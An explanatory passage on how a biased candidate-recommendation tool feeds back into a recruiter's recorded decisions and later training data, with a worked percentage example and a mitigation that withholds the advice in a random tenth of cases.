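Advice of this kind can contaminate the next set of training data. Suppose a recruiter, without advice, picks candidates from groups A and B equally often when they are equally good. Her firm installs a tool that recommends the A candidate in 80% of such pairs, and she follows it 90% of the time. She now picks A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs, and the firm records these as her decisions. If an engineer trains the next tool on these records and has it recommend the candidate she is more likely to pick, it will recommend A every time. The next set of records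 will then have her picking A in 90% of pairs. Reward inference on either set would wrongly indicate that she prefers group A.

The decisions can also spread beyond the firm's own files. People list their jobs on public career profiles, and developers train language models on large collections of public web pages. A hire recommended by a biased tool could therefore appear in a later model's training text as an ordinary fact about who does that job.

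A firm can limit this by recording what the tool advised in each case and hiding the advice in a random tenth of cases. In that tenth of the recruiter's file, she would choose A and B equally often.
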